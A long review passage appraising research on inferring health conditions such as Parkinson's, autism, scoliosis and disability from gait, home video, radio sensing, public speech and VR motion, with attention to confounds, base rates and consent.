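High accuracy is possible with ordinary equipment. For *A deep learning-based silhouette gait detection framework for fall risk classification* (2026), Chu, Kuo and colleagues in Taiwan used iPhones to film 29 people with Parkinson's and 11 healthy people of similar age walking back and forth along a path of about 3.6 metres. A neural network classified two-second clips of their silhouettes from the side, and a majority vote over each person's clips decided the result. They report 96.6% sensitivity, 92.2% specificity and an AUC of 0.994.

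Those figures warrant caution. The 92.2% specificity must be an average over several runs or a count of something other than people, because classifying ten of the 11 healthy people correctly would give 90.9% and classifying all 11 correctly would give 100%. The groups also differed in sex, with men making up 16 of the 29 patients but only two of the 11 healthy people. A rule that labelled every man a patient and every woman healthy would have had 55% sensitivity and 82% specificity. The patients had lived with the disease for more than seven years on average and were off their medication, so they were easier to detect than people with early or treated Parkinson's. Chu and colleagues describe a cross-site check in their methods, but they recruited participants through the neurology clinic of one teaching hospital.

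Where a person is recorded can matter more than how they walk. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) examined 65 people with Parkinson's and 68 without, all of whom had walked over a pressure-sensitive walkway. One site had supplied only patients, another only healthy people, and a third, in Seattle, 16 patients and 19 controls.

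| What the model used | Where the team tested it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The site alone, with no gait data | All three sites | 0.955 |
| 159 gait measures | All three sites | 0.882 |
| 159 gait measures | Seattle only | 0.668 |
| 159 gait measures, trained at the other two sites | Seattle only | 0.576 |

No participant appeared in both the training and the test data, but this usual safeguard did not help. The Seattle group was small, and the confidence interval for the 0.668 runs from 0.48 to 0.84, so this dataset cannot show whether the walkway detects Parkinson's well or hardly at all.

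Age and body size can confound a model's results in the same way. Wang and colleagues used recordings from sensors in the shoes of 63 people who had Parkinson's, Huntington's disease, ALS or none of these. A model that sorted them into the four groups by gait had an average AUC of 0.832, but one that used only age, sex, height, weight and body mass index reached 0.812. When the team removed the measures that depend directly on walking speed and matched the groups for age, the gait model's AUC fell to 0.585. Huntington's was the exception, because its irregular stride times remained informative after adjustment for age and speed.

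An employer or insurer could still learn something about a person's health from slow walking, as it could from coughs in the COVID-19 recordings, but it usually already knows the person's age.

### Wrist recordings from before a diagnosis

Pelicioni and colleagues studied people who did not yet have a Parkinson's diagnosis. They used a week of wrist recordings from 73,413 members of UK Biobank, a long-running health study of British adults, and then followed their health records for up to ten years. Parkinson's appeared in the records of 314 of them.

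People whose diagnosis came within 40 months had averaged 4,043 steps a day, compared with 6,370 for people who remained free of the disease. They had also walked more slowly and swung their arms less. Those still 81 to 119 months from a diagnosis had averaged 5,585 steps.

These are differences between groups, and the groups overlap heavily. If step counts roughly follow a bell curve, step count alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 for a diagnosis within 40 months and 0.59 for one that is 81 to 119 months away. These figures partly reflect age, since the future patients averaged about 68 and the others 62. Only 0.4% of the members later received a diagnosis, so if a test had 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would later be diagnosed. Pelicioni and colleagues write that their measures need testing in other groups before anyone applies them to individuals.

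Kahl, Schalkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Movement‐Tracking for Prodromal Parkinson's Disease Detection*, ran that kind of test on five earlier UK Biobank models, which use measures of daily activity, such as the longest stretch of sitting, rather than gait. In UK Biobank, the models had detected people at least two years before a recorded Parkinson's diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.72. The team applied them to British and German volunteers with a sleep disorder that makes people act out their dreams and leads to Parkinson's or a related dementia in nearly 90% of cases. The AUC fell to 0.62 in the British group and 0.59 in the German one. Both groups were fairly small, and only the German result differed significantly from the original.

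Kahl and colleagues suspect that the original models detected people who were already ill, because UK Biobank often records a Parkinson's diagnosis years late. That would be a serious flaw for a doctor who wants early warning, but the models would still expose people who want to keep their illness private, because they would detect Parkinson's before it reaches the medical record.

### Scoliosis from a silhouette

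Scoliosis usually appears in adolescence, and school screening often requires children to undress. Researchers hope to replace that examination with a short video of the child walking. In *Scoliosis5K*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 988 people from nine sites, half of them aged between 13 and 16. Clinical screening had classified 537 as negative, 289 as neutral and 162 as positive.

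Calling everyone negative would be right 54% of the time. The best silhouette-only model was right 77.8% of the time. A model that used only one still colour image from each clip reached 82.8%, and the full system, which added colour video and silhouettes, reached 83.8%. Most of the usable information therefore came from how the teenagers looked rather than how they moved. Some of it may have come from the background, which was partly visible in the colour images.

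The sites differed in how many positive cases they had, and people with scoliosis contributed about three walks each, while most others contributed one. When Peng and colleagues compared only people from the same site with a similar number of walks, the average AUC fell from 0.950 to 0.879, and the AUC for the positive category fell from 0.943 to 0.819. Some real signal evidently remains, but the team did not test the system on data from a site not used in training.

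Chen and colleagues tested ScoliDetect on a separate group of 454 people, and it reached an AUC of 0.972. However, all 282 people with scoliosis came from one hospital, while 155 of the 172 without it came from a school. A program that only identified the building would have reached 0.951. Among patients at the hospital that supplied the labelled training data, where this shortcut was not available, the same version of the system reached only 0.656. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to more varied patients and recording conditions at that hospital. That may be part of the reason, but the difference between the buildings explains the gap at least as well. Even at the higher accuracy, Chen and colleagues estimate that about 42% of the pupils flagged would have scoliosis in a school where 5% of pupils do.

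A stronger design tests the model on each site in turn, after training it only on the others. *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion* does this with four groups of Parkinson's recordings. The design works only if each site has both mild and severe cases, or both patients and healthy people, which is not true of many collections.

### What eight kinds of sensor reveal

Cities and companies sometimes choose depth cameras, thermal cameras or radar on the grounds that these protect privacy better than video. *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim by recording 199 adults with eight kinds of sensor at once, two of which used changes in Wi-Fi signals as people walked past. Participants walked normally, fast, with a backpack and carrying a crate of bottles, and 64 returned months later for at least one more session. The table gives the best identification result for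 each sensor. The last column shows how well a model distinguished the four ways of walking in people who were not in its training data, where guessing would give 25%.

| Sensor | Identifying a person in the same session | Identifying a person in another session | Recognising the way of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Over 99% | Over half, under 80% | 91–94% |
| Depth camera | Over 99% | Over half, under 80% | 93–97% |
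| Near-infrared camera | Over 99% | Over half, under 80% | 96–98% |
| Thermal camera | Over 99% | Over half, under 80% | 89–92% |
| Lidar (laser scanning) | Over 99% | Over half, under 80% | 98% |
| Radar | Over 80% | Near chance | 31–65% |
| Wi-Fi (two methods) | Over 99% | Near chance | 34–46% |

The cameras and lidar also revealed gender reliably, and height and weight to some extent. Age estimates were close to guesses, but all the participants were between 18 and 34.

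Todt and colleagues did not test for health conditions and recruited only people who could walk without aid, so their recordings cannot show whether lidar or a thermal camera would detect Parkinson's. At most, the results hint that a sensor able to detect a backpack would probably also detect a pronounced limp. It might miss a slightly reduced arm swing, which changes a person's outline far less than carrying a crate of bottles does. The results do show that replacing video with depth or thermal images preserves most of the information about how someone moves.

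### What a camera at a distance could capture

Cameras can record a person's silhouette without their cooperation. In *GAITSNIPPET*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used silhouettes from supermarket cameras to identify people, and their software ranked the right person first 77.5% of the time in a test set of 1,000 people. That fell to 40.3% when the software used joint positions instead, which suggests that much of what identifies a person lies in body shape. The study tested only identification, not whether silhouettes reveal health conditions.

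A distant camera with a clear view could in principle capture step timing, differences between left and right, arm swing and posture. It could not measure the pressure under each foot, which requires a pressure-sensing walkway or sensors in the shoes. To measure actual step length, it would need markings of known size on the ground. Clinical teams get cleaner data because their patients cooperate. *A Dual-Use Framework for Clinical Gait Analysis* (2025) uses recordings from sensors on the head, lower back and both feet. Chu and colleagues filmed people walking alone in good light, whereas a shopper may be half hidden behind a trolley.

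A watch requires far less cooperation from its owner, who only has to wear it. A company that holds the data needs no clinic visit, camera or special walking test. It also gets data on thousands of strides a day, which is enough to measure variability properly.

### Other reasons for an unusual walk

Everyday habits can look like symptoms. Pelicioni and colleagues found that people who later developed Parkinson's spent more time walking with their hands held still, but healthy people also hold their hands still when they text or carry something. Shoes also affect how people walk. Todt and colleagues asked participants not to wear heels or loose clothing, and a classifier trained on people in flat shoes might misclassify someone in heels.

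Injuries are a bigger gap in the evidence because researchers usually exclude people who have them. Chen and colleagues left out anyone with another condition that affected walking, and Chu and colleagues left out people with a history of stroke or severe joint and muscle problems. These exclusions make sense in a study of one disease, but a classifier trained this way can only assign the categories its developers gave it. If it analysed a teenager with cerebral palsy or a sprained ankle, it would still have to label them "scoliosis" or "no scoliosis", and its published accuracy doesn't measure how often it would be wrong in such cases.

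More footage would correct some of these errors. A person carries a heavy bag only on some days, so a program that averaged over several weeks could largely discount its effect. An old knee injury or a lifelong disability affects every recording, so the same averaging would raise the program's statistical confidence in a wrong answer.

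## What home video and in-home sensors reveal

A camera on the wall can film the same family for months, but research on home video started with clips of about two minutes that parents sent to scientists studying autism. Autism affects communication and social behaviour and often involves repetitive movements. Specialists diagnose it by watching the child and questioning the parents, so a video contains some of the evidence they use.

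### People watched the first videos

In *Mobile detection of autism through machine learning on home video* (2018), Tariq, Daniels and colleagues at Stanford University examined whether people without clinical training could do part of the specialist's job. They collected 162 videos, 116 of autistic children and 46 of other children, some directly from parents and others from YouTube. Three raters, from a pool of nine students and working professionals, watched each video and answered 30 multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as eye contact and smiling, which typically took four minutes per video.

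Software did only the last step, classifying the children from the raters' answers. The group used eight classifiers it had earlier trained on score sheets from standard autism examinations. The best one needed only five of the answers and had a sensitivity of 94.5%, a specificity of 77.4% and an AUC of 0.92. Five of the other seven correctly identified fewer than half of the children without autism, and one of those five identified none. This may be because the classifiers' training data came overwhelmingly from autistic children. One was trained on 612 children with autism and 15 without.

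The autistic children in the videos were also almost two years older on average than the others. Tariq and colleagues then collected 66 more videos, in which the age gap was only six months, and recruited new raters. Sensitivity fell to 87.8% and specificity to 72.7%. About 1 in 31 American children has autism, and at that rate about one in ten of the children flagged would have it.

Parents who took part had agreed to the research, but the method does not depend on their cooperation. An earlier study, *The Potential of Accelerating Early Detection of Autism through Content Analysis* (Fusaro, Daniels and colleagues, 2014), assessed 100 public YouTube videos of children aged 1 to 15.

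### Software takes over the watching

*Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues, 2026) replaced the raters with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model that accepts video. The researchers trained it further on 400 videos that clinicians had scored for 30 behaviours, then tested it on 99 other children, 49 of them autistic. When asked directly whether each child was autistic, the original model identified 16 of the 49 and the retrained model identified 31. The best result, 76.8% accuracy, came from passing the retrained model's 30 scores to a separate classifier.

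The original model was right for 60 of the 99 children. Clinicians' direct verdicts were right for 69.7%, which suggests that a clip of about 90 seconds often contains too little evidence for anyone to judge. The clips also came from three sources with different shares of autistic children. A rule that labelled every child in the American group autistic, and no child in the YouTube or Bangladeshi groups, would have been right for 61 children.

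Other teams measure specific behaviours instead of prompting a general model to assess the video. For *Automated AI based identification of autism spectrum disorder from home videos* (2025), Kim, Do and colleagues had South Korean parents film tasks lasting less than a minute, such as calling the child's name or playing with a ball. Software transcribed the speech, tracked the child's body and measured how long the child took to respond. Autistic children took an average of 5.3 seconds to respond to their name and the others took 3.6, but the two groups' times overlapped heavily. Combining several measures with age and sex gave an AUC of 0.83, which fell to 0.73 on a separate set of noisy videos. The autistic children the system missed tended to have milder symptoms. The study used 510 videos, and some children appeared in more than one, although the abstract describes 510 children.

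In *Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Huynh, Kline and colleagues (2025) analysed gaze, head position and facial expression in 688 videos from a phone game for parents and children.

Ordinary family footage contains no set tasks. *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing such footage, with 43 clips of preschool children playing freely at home, 12 of whom were autistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a list of signs to look for and no further training, was right 69% of the time, compared with 72% for calling no child autistic. The model wrongly flagged nine of the 31 other children in all three runs.

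The model's labels also changed between runs, which analysing each video only once would not reveal. Li and colleagues tried eight ways of using the model, and repeating a run changed the labels of between 16% and 37% of the clips, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

To make the decision more consistent, Li and colleagues had the model list the behaviours it saw, with times, and left the verdict to a fixed formula. A second model adjusted the list for the child's age. Each type of behaviour then added a weight to the child's total,

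$$w = \ln\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}},$$

which is larger for behaviours that are much more common in autistic children than in others. A clear repetitive movement has a weight of 1.84, meaning that it is about six times as common in autistic children. A total of 1.5 flags the child, so one clear instance is enough. An uncertain instance counts for a quarter as much.

This raised accuracy to 86%, with 64% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The software missed three of the 12 autistic children in every run because the model had listed almost nothing for them. Li and colleagues also chose the cutoff using the same children. The confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.72 to 1.00, and age alone gave an AUC of 0.71.

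### The products that regulators have authorised

In 2021 the FDA, the American medical regulator, authorised a home-video autism product that its maker, Cognoa, now sells as Canvas Dx. Parents upload videos and fill in a questionnaire, and a clinician fills in another. Specialists trained by the company watch the videos and record what they see, and software combines the three sets of answers. The version described in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (2025) still relied on people to watch the videos.

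In the FDA's trial of 425 children, the software declined to give a result for 68%. The percentages imply that 63 of the 122 autistic children got a correct positive result. Fifteen of the 303 other children got a false positive. The software has since given results more often. *Digital Mental Health* (2026), a review of authorised products, reports that 63% of 254 patients got a result in ordinary use. In Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu's *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (2026), 22 of 28 children at a Washington clinic got a result, and 20 of those results matched the specialist's diagnosis. Nineteen of the 28 were autistic, and a positive result is much more likely to be correct in a group with such a high proportion of autistic children.

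None of these figures would apply to someone analysing a family's videos in secret, because that person would not have the parent and clinician questionnaires. Another authorised product, EarliTec, tracks young children's eye movements in specialist clinics rather than using home video, according to *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* (2023).

### Infants filmed by their parents

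Cerebral palsy can be visible in a baby's movements long before the average age of diagnosis, 19 months. At about three months, healthy babies make continuous small "fidgety" movements, and trained assessors treat missing or abnormal ones as a warning sign. Passmore, Kwong and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this assessment in *Automated identification of abnormal infant movements from smart phone videos*, using 503 three-minute videos of 341 infants, most of which parents had filmed at home with a special app. They used software to track 18 points on each baby's body and correct for camera movement, and a neural network to detect abnormal movements in clips of about five seconds.

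The network learned to predict the assessors' ratings, which are not diagnoses of cerebral palsy. It had an AUC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 65%, and 28% of its flags matched those ratings. Clothes that covered the hands and feet made tracking worse, and the team excluded 19 videos in which the software could not locate enough of the body.

At a follow-up at age two, babies whom the network had flagged scored 10.7 points lower on a test of motor development than the others, but only when the network was also given the baby's age at filming and whether the baby had been born extremely early. When it used movement alone, the difference was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the apparent predictive power therefore came from two facts that hospitals already have.

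Groos, Adde and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy*, did predict later diagnoses from clinical videos of high-risk infants, and 68% of the infants they flagged had cerebral palsy. But 15% of the infants in those videos had the condition, compared with about 0.2% of the general population. If Passmore's network detected cerebral palsy as well as it detects abnormal ratings, about one in 220 of the infants it flagged in the general population would have it. Such tools are becoming easier to obtain, and Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026) have published one as *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*.

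### Parkinson's disease on wall cameras

Parkinson's disease changes how people turn around as well as how they walk in a straight line. For *Understanding how people with Parkinson's disease turn in gait*, researchers filmed patients for several days with wall-mounted cameras in a home-like setting, with no script and no researcher present. The 85 hours of video contained almost 4,000 turns. In *Your turn*, Cheng, Morgan and colleagues (2025) developed software that measures such turns by reconstructing a 3D skeleton and calculating how far the hips and knees rotate.

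Both projects aim to track a disease that doctors have already diagnosed. The camera study was a pilot with too few people for its results to apply to patients in general, and the researchers expect that studying early Parkinson's would take more participants and possibly longer recording. The study's thousands of turns came from only a few patients, so they provide little evidence of how those patients differ from everyone else. The study is therefore much weaker evidence for covert detection than readers might assume from the number of turns.

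### Measuring people with radio waves

A radio sensor can follow someone around a room without a camera. It sends out a weak signal and measures the reflections. The time a reflection takes to return gives the person's distance, and repeated measurements give their speed. For example, someone who walks straight towards the sensor and goes from five metres away to three in two seconds is moving at one metre per second. A sensor with several antennas can also detect direction, so it can measure the speed of people who walk diagonally.

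Breathing moves the chest by only a few millimetres, but this shifts the phase of the reflected wave, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle:

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{4\pi\,\Delta d}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\Delta d$ is the chest's movement and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. With a wavelength of five centimetres, a movement of five millimetres shifts the phase by 72 degrees. Long periods with little movement and steady breathing suggest sleep, and changes in breathing help show how deep the sleep is.

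A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used this method to detect Parkinson's, which can affect breathing years before it causes a tremor. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson's disease using nocturnal breathing signals*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained and tested a neural network on nearly 12,000 nights of breathing from 7,671 people. Most of them wore a belt around the chest or abdomen during a sleep study. The radio test covered 25 people with Parkinson's and 28 without, over about 2,600 nights.

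From a single night of radio data, the network had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83%. When Yang and colleagues used each person's median score over many nights, it classified all 53 people correctly. However, only 28 of them did not have the condition, and a perfect result in 28 people is compatible with a true specificity as low as 88%. At a base rate of 1%, fewer than one in ten people flagged by a test with that specificity would have the condition.

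All 25 patients came from two Parkinson's studies, while 18 of the 28 healthy people came from other projects, so the network could have learned to recognise the study rather than the disease. Yang and colleagues checked this by leaving out each study in turn during training. The AUC was still 0.88 and 0.89 on the two studies that included both patients and healthy people. It was 0.85 on belt recordings from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

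There is less evidence for detection before diagnosis, and it comes from recordings made with belts. The network flagged nine of 12 people who were undiagnosed when recorded but had a diagnosis by a second visit about six years later.

### Whether "camera-free" means private

A radio sensor does not record faces or nudity, which is a real benefit in a bedroom, but it offers much less protection for health information. Yang and colleagues' neural network detected Parkinson's from breathing, which they say no physician can do today. A person watching the same sleeper on video would therefore probably learn less about the disease than the network did.

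Todt and colleagues compared gait sensors and found that radar is poor at recognising people months later. This hardly matters in a home, because whoever holds the data often knows the address and who sleeps in the room. Guests may not notice a radar sensor, because it is a small box with no lens and works in the dark.

Another risk is that the sensor measures the wrong body. Yang and colleagues discarded nights when a fan or a pet had distorted the breathing signal. One of the two Parkinson's studies required participants to live with at most one other person, and both allowed at most one pet that could walk around. Results from these homes may not hold for a family of five, where a sensor could attribute one person's breathing to another.

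### Other people and objects in the home

Parents who submit a two-minute clip choose what to share, but a permanent camera also records the bad days. *Exploring the Parkinson patients' perspective on home-based video recording for movement analysis* describes a system that would measure movement continuously, even during sleep. Yang and colleagues used radio sensing and needed only 12 nights per person to get highly repeatable results.

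Young children cannot give informed consent, so parents decide for them. A child whose parents submit a video for an autism study may object years later to the label or to the recording. Visitors might not know there is a camera. Care workers usually know, but they could lose their jobs if they refuse to be filmed, and a camera that measures how a patient walks also records the worker, whose movements may reveal a health problem such as a bad back.

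Viewers can sometimes infer a condition from home video without analysing movement, because they can see a hoist above the bed, an oxygen machine or a nurse who arrives every morning. Object-detection software could search video from thousands of homes for such things, and Kim and colleagues already use a free program of this kind in their autism system. The inference can still be wrong, since the oxygen machine may belong to a visiting relative.

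### Footage made for other reasons

Parents who submit a video for diagnosis want an answer, follow filming instructions and can explain what the camera missed. People who install a camera to deter burglars or watch a sleeping baby have not asked for a medical opinion. The research applies better to some kinds of non-diagnostic footage than to others.

| Purpose of the footage | Closest research | Main differences |
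|---|---|---|
| Home security | Free-play clips (Li and colleagues) | Parents filmed one child for several minutes, while a security camera may catch people only briefly and from above |
| Baby monitoring | Infant movement videos (Passmore and colleagues) | The assessment needs an awake baby lying on its back with nobody touching it, while a monitor mostly films a sleeping baby, often under covers |
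| Elder care | Wall cameras and radio sensors for Parkinson's (Yang and colleagues for radio) | The equipment and length of recording are similar, but most of the participants with Parkinson's already had a diagnosis |

Elder care is the closest match. The sensors stay in place for months, and the residents are at an age when Parkinson's is more common. A family that installs sensors to detect falls may already be collecting the movement or breathing data needed to infer health conditions. If the resident has dementia, a relative may have agreed to the monitoring on their behalf.

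## Public speeches, online videos and virtual-reality recordings

Most patients in the clinical studies knew that researchers were recording them because of their health. Actors on talk shows and gamers who post replays are recorded for other reasons, and anyone can download the recordings. Research on this material comes closest to testing what a stranger could learn about someone's health without a medical encounter.

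### Celebrities before and after a diagnosis

Parkinson's can change speech years before it causes obvious trouble with movement. Clinics rarely have recordings from that period because nobody had a reason to make them, but television archives do. In *ParkCeleb*, Favaro, Butala and colleagues (2024) collected YouTube videos of 40 celebrities who had disclosed that they had Parkinson's. The recordings run from 10 years before diagnosis to 20 years after, and include studio interviews, press conferences and red-carpet events.

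The researchers matched these speakers with 40 controls of similar age and the same sex, ethnicity and nationality. Because controls have no diagnosis date, the researchers assigned each one the date of a matched patient. Old recordings could then be compared with other old recordings, which reduces the risk that a model would separate the groups by improvements in microphones over the decades rather than by signs of disease.

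The analysis of change over time focused on 15 of the patients and 15 controls. Pitch variation, pause length, speaking rate and syllable length all changed as the disease progressed. The best classifiers reached an AUC of 0.72 on speech from ten years before diagnosis, 0.75 from five years before and 0.93 from after diagnosis. The best accuracies for the same periods were 69%, 73% and 87%.

With 15 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.72 would run from about 0.54 to 0.90. The ten-year result could therefore be strong or barely better than guessing, and the rise to 0.75 is too small to be meaningful.

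### Hindsight and prediction

Favaro and colleagues chose their speakers knowing who had become ill, and sorted the recordings by counting back from the date of diagnosis, which nobody knew when the recordings were made. If the early signal is real, a program could have detected it at the time, but it would have been used on the general public instead of two equal groups. At the 0.4% rate of later diagnosis in the UK Biobank wrist recordings, a test with 69% sensitivity and 69% specificity would be right for roughly one in a hundred of the people it flagged.

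Hindsight is a more obvious problem in a study of one speaker. Pettorino and Maffia (2024), in *Analyzing changes in parkinsonian speech over time*, measured the rhythm of 20 speech samples from the actor Alan Alda, recorded between 1979 and 2021. Vowels took up an abnormally large share of his speaking time some years before his Parkinson's diagnosis. But anyone who knows the year of a diagnosis can look for a change shortly before it, and a voice changes for many reasons over four decades. A study of one speaker also cannot show how often the same change appears in people who stay well.

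Zhong, Janse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Non-Diagnostic Speech Data for Developing Parkinson's Disease Classifiers*, came closer to the situation of an unknown person by using Dutch recordings from a laboratory study of turn-taking in conversation. Participants in that study named pictures and answered recorded questions. A model trained and tested on these recordings had an AUC of 0.84, the same as when the team trained and tested it on PC-GITA, a Colombian collection made for diagnosing Parkinson's. Matching the Colombian result took some preparation, such as joining short clips and balancing the groups, but speech can evidently be informative even when it doesn't come from a diagnostic test.

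The model did much worse when the team trained it on the Colombian recordings and tested it on 60 Dutch speakers. It labelled nearly everyone as having Parkinson's, with 99% sensitivity and 7% specificity. Its AUC was still 0.74, so it tended to give patients higher scores than healthy speakers, and much of the error came from where the cutoff was set. A company with enough labelled Dutch recordings could adjust the cutoff, but someone with only a downloaded model and one stranger's voice wouldn't know where to set it.

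Even among the Dutch speakers, some of the model's classifications depended on chance. Zhong and colleagues trained the model five times, changing only the random number that started each run. For 11 participants, the share of recordings that the model classified correctly varied by more than 50 percentage points between runs.

### Interviews from a public archive

Unlike celebrities, most patients are not used to speaking in public. In *CARE*, Gimeno-Gómez, Botelho and colleagues (July 2026) released a larger collection based on interviews with ordinary people. The videos come from Health Experience Insights, a public archive at the University of Oxford where patients and carers describe life with an illness to help others understand it. The collection covers 612 people and 143.5 hours of video.

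Four of the 12 conditions affect the brain or nerves: stroke, epilepsy, Parkinson's and motor neuron disease. Another four affect breathing or the mouth: lung cancer, asthma, COVID-19 and cleft lip and palate. The rest are depression, psychosis, fibromyalgia and chronic pain. Researchers who download CARE get measurements taken from the videos, such as pause lengths, voice embeddings, gaze direction, blinking, and the positions of 68 points on the face and 33 on the body.

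This work does not show how well models detect the conditions. Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues supply a sample program for separating people with Parkinson's from controls, but they publish no result for it and no detection accuracy for any other condition. They do report scores for language models that used written summaries of the interviews to fill in details about each person. The model they chose, gpt-oss-120b, gave the right main condition for 22 of 24 patients whose details a person had also entered by hand, but it matched the full list of current symptoms for only seven. Because the summaries openly describe people's illnesses, these scores do not measure how well a model could detect a condition from someone's voice or face.

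CARE does improve on many earlier collections in its choice of controls. Most are carers and relatives who also talk about illness, so a model cannot separate the groups just by detecting that someone is discussing a painful subject. But the groups still differ in other ways, including sex. More than 70% of the controls are women, compared with about 30% of the people with psychosis, so a program that recognised only a speaker's sex could separate those two groups with about 70% accuracy.

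### Motion from a virtual-reality game

In the virtual-reality game Beat Saber, players swing swords in time to music. The equipment tracks the head and both hands, and players upload the recordings to a site called BeatLeader. *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Rack and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,006 players about their bodies, backgrounds, health, habits and equipment, then tried to predict their answers from their movements.

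The researchers reduced the answers to 50 binary attributes and downloaded each player's 100 most recent recordings. Each frame contains 21 numbers, three for the position and four for the orientation of the head and each hand. They used the first 1,024 frames of each recording, or about 7 to 17 seconds at the usual frame rates. They trained a separate neural network for each attribute and averaged its predictions over a player's 100 recordings.

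For each round of testing, they set aside ten players with each value of the attribute, so guessing would be right half the time. They ran three to seven rounds per attribute and added up the results. By the usual 5% standard, the networks beat guessing on 41 of the 50 attributes. The table shows some of the results. The p-value is the probability of doing at least this well by guessing.

| Attribute | Players tested | Correct from one recording | Correct from 100 recordings | p-value for 100 recordings |
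|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 60 | 76.5% | 86.7% | Below 0.001 |
| Age | 60 | 64.9% | 78.3% | Below 0.001 |
| Substance use | 100 | 55.9% | 64.0% | 0.002 |
| Any mental disability | 100 | 52.6% | 63.0% | 0.006 |
| Sex | 100 | 56.5% | 63.0% | 0.006 |
| Any physical disability | 100 | 54.5% | 62.0% | 0.010 |
| Past COVID-19 | 100 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 0.14 |
| Colour blindness | 100 | 50.4% | 52.0% | 0.38 |

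### How clearly the game revealed disability

*Truth in Motion* (Nair, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), a later overview of privacy in virtual reality, states that mental and physical disabilities "could clearly be discerned" from the game recordings. The figures do not justify "clearly". The networks were wrong about 37 of 100 players for mental disability and 38 of 100 for physical disability. If 10% of players had a mental disability, and the network correctly classified 63% of players with one and 63% of players without, about 16% of the players it flagged would have a mental disability.

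The p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence. The 100 players were drawn from the same pool in five rounds of 20. The test included at most 50 different people with each type of disability, and fewer if anyone was drawn twice, but the calculation treats all 100 results as independent. Testing 50 attributes also makes it more likely that some will appear significant by chance. The strictest common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.001. Neither disability result meets that threshold, although both would pass a milder correction that tolerates a small share of false discoveries.

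An earlier version of the paper, posted eight days before the one with these figures, gives more reason for doubt. Accuracy was 55% for mental disability (11 of 20 correct, p = 0.41) and 60% for physical disability (12 of 20 correct, p = 0.25). On single recordings, the network for mental disability was right 48.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

The later results may still reflect something real, possibly age, which the networks predicted fairly well. Older players may be more likely to have a disability, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have inferred some attributes from others. The study could also understate what motion reveals. It grouped all mental disabilities together, and a tremor and a missing limb would both count as physical disabilities although they affect movement quite differently. People whose disability makes it hard to swing their arms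 quickly may not play Beat Saber at all.

The same kind of recording is far better at identifying people. *Truth in Motion* describes another experiment, in which a model picked out the right player from more than 55,000 with 94% accuracy after 100 seconds of motion and 73% accuracy after ten seconds. Identification may be the greater risk for someone with a hidden disability. If a player uses a false name to talk about having epilepsy in a virtual support group, their movements could link them to an account they use for work, without anyone having to infer epilepsy from the movements.

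A dishonest developer could also design a game to collect health information. Nair and colleagues built an escape-room game whose puzzles secretly measured its 50 players, and inferred more than 25 attributes within a few minutes. The Beat Saber networks could not detect colour blindness, but a puzzle that required players to tell red from green might reveal it immediately.

### Public recordings and consent

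Pettorino and Maffia state that their study of Alda needed no ethical approval because the recordings were public. People may watch a public interview, but giving one does not mean agreeing to a medical assessment, least of all by software that did not exist at the time. Zhong and colleagues set a higher standard when they suggest testing existing speech for Parkinson's "with the consent of the potential patients".

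Researchers have a reasonable case for using public recordings, because speech from before a diagnosis is scarce and the celebrities in ParkCeleb had already disclosed their disease. But those celebrities had not necessarily agreed to let strangers look for signs of it in interviews from ten years earlier, when they were still signing contracts and buying insurance. An insurer could cite such an analysis in a dispute over what a customer knew at the time.

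The controls are in a more awkward position because they had disclosed no such illness. The researchers had to assume that they did not have Parkinson's, and when a classifier flags one of them, the result is a guess about the health of a recognisable person. The ParkCeleb repository replaces speakers' names with codes, but each speaker's folder links to the original YouTube videos, where anyone can see who the speaker is.

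CARE has stronger safeguards. Research ethics committees approved the original interview studies, and researchers who want the data must agree to use it only for non-commercial research and not to identify participants. These rules protect the interviewees more than they protect someone who has never spoken about an illness but whose voice a company later analyses using methods developed with CARE. Similarly, the players who answered the Beat Saber survey made it possible to guess at the health of players who did not. The CARE interviewees agreed to be filmed to help other patients, and some might object to helping build a tool that exposes those patients.

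Strangers have long speculated about the health of public figures, and some professions restrict their members from doing so. Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association has told its members not to offer a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission. The rule followed a magazine's survey of psychiatrists about Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate. The rule does not apply to a journalist or political opponent who runs a downloaded classifier on a candidate's speeches. If the classifier wrongly indicates Parkinson's, the candidate may have to release medical records to refute the result.

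## Tests of general-purpose AI models that accept audio or video

A journalist who wants to check a candidate's speeches for Parkinson's can now upload a clip to a general-purpose AI model that accepts audio and ask in plain English whether the speaker sounds ill. Until recently, the journalist needed a classifier, some skill in running it and a sensible cutoff. The journalist can also ask the general-purpose model about dementia, depression or heart disease, and it will often give reasons for its answer.

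General-purpose models make it easier to guess health conditions from recordings, but the guesses are not necessarily more accurate. The developers of a medical classifier train it on people with known diagnoses and normally publish an error rate, but nobody publishes one for every question a user might ask a general model. A company that runs a general model can train it to refuse health questions, but a user can switch to a downloadable model that answers them.

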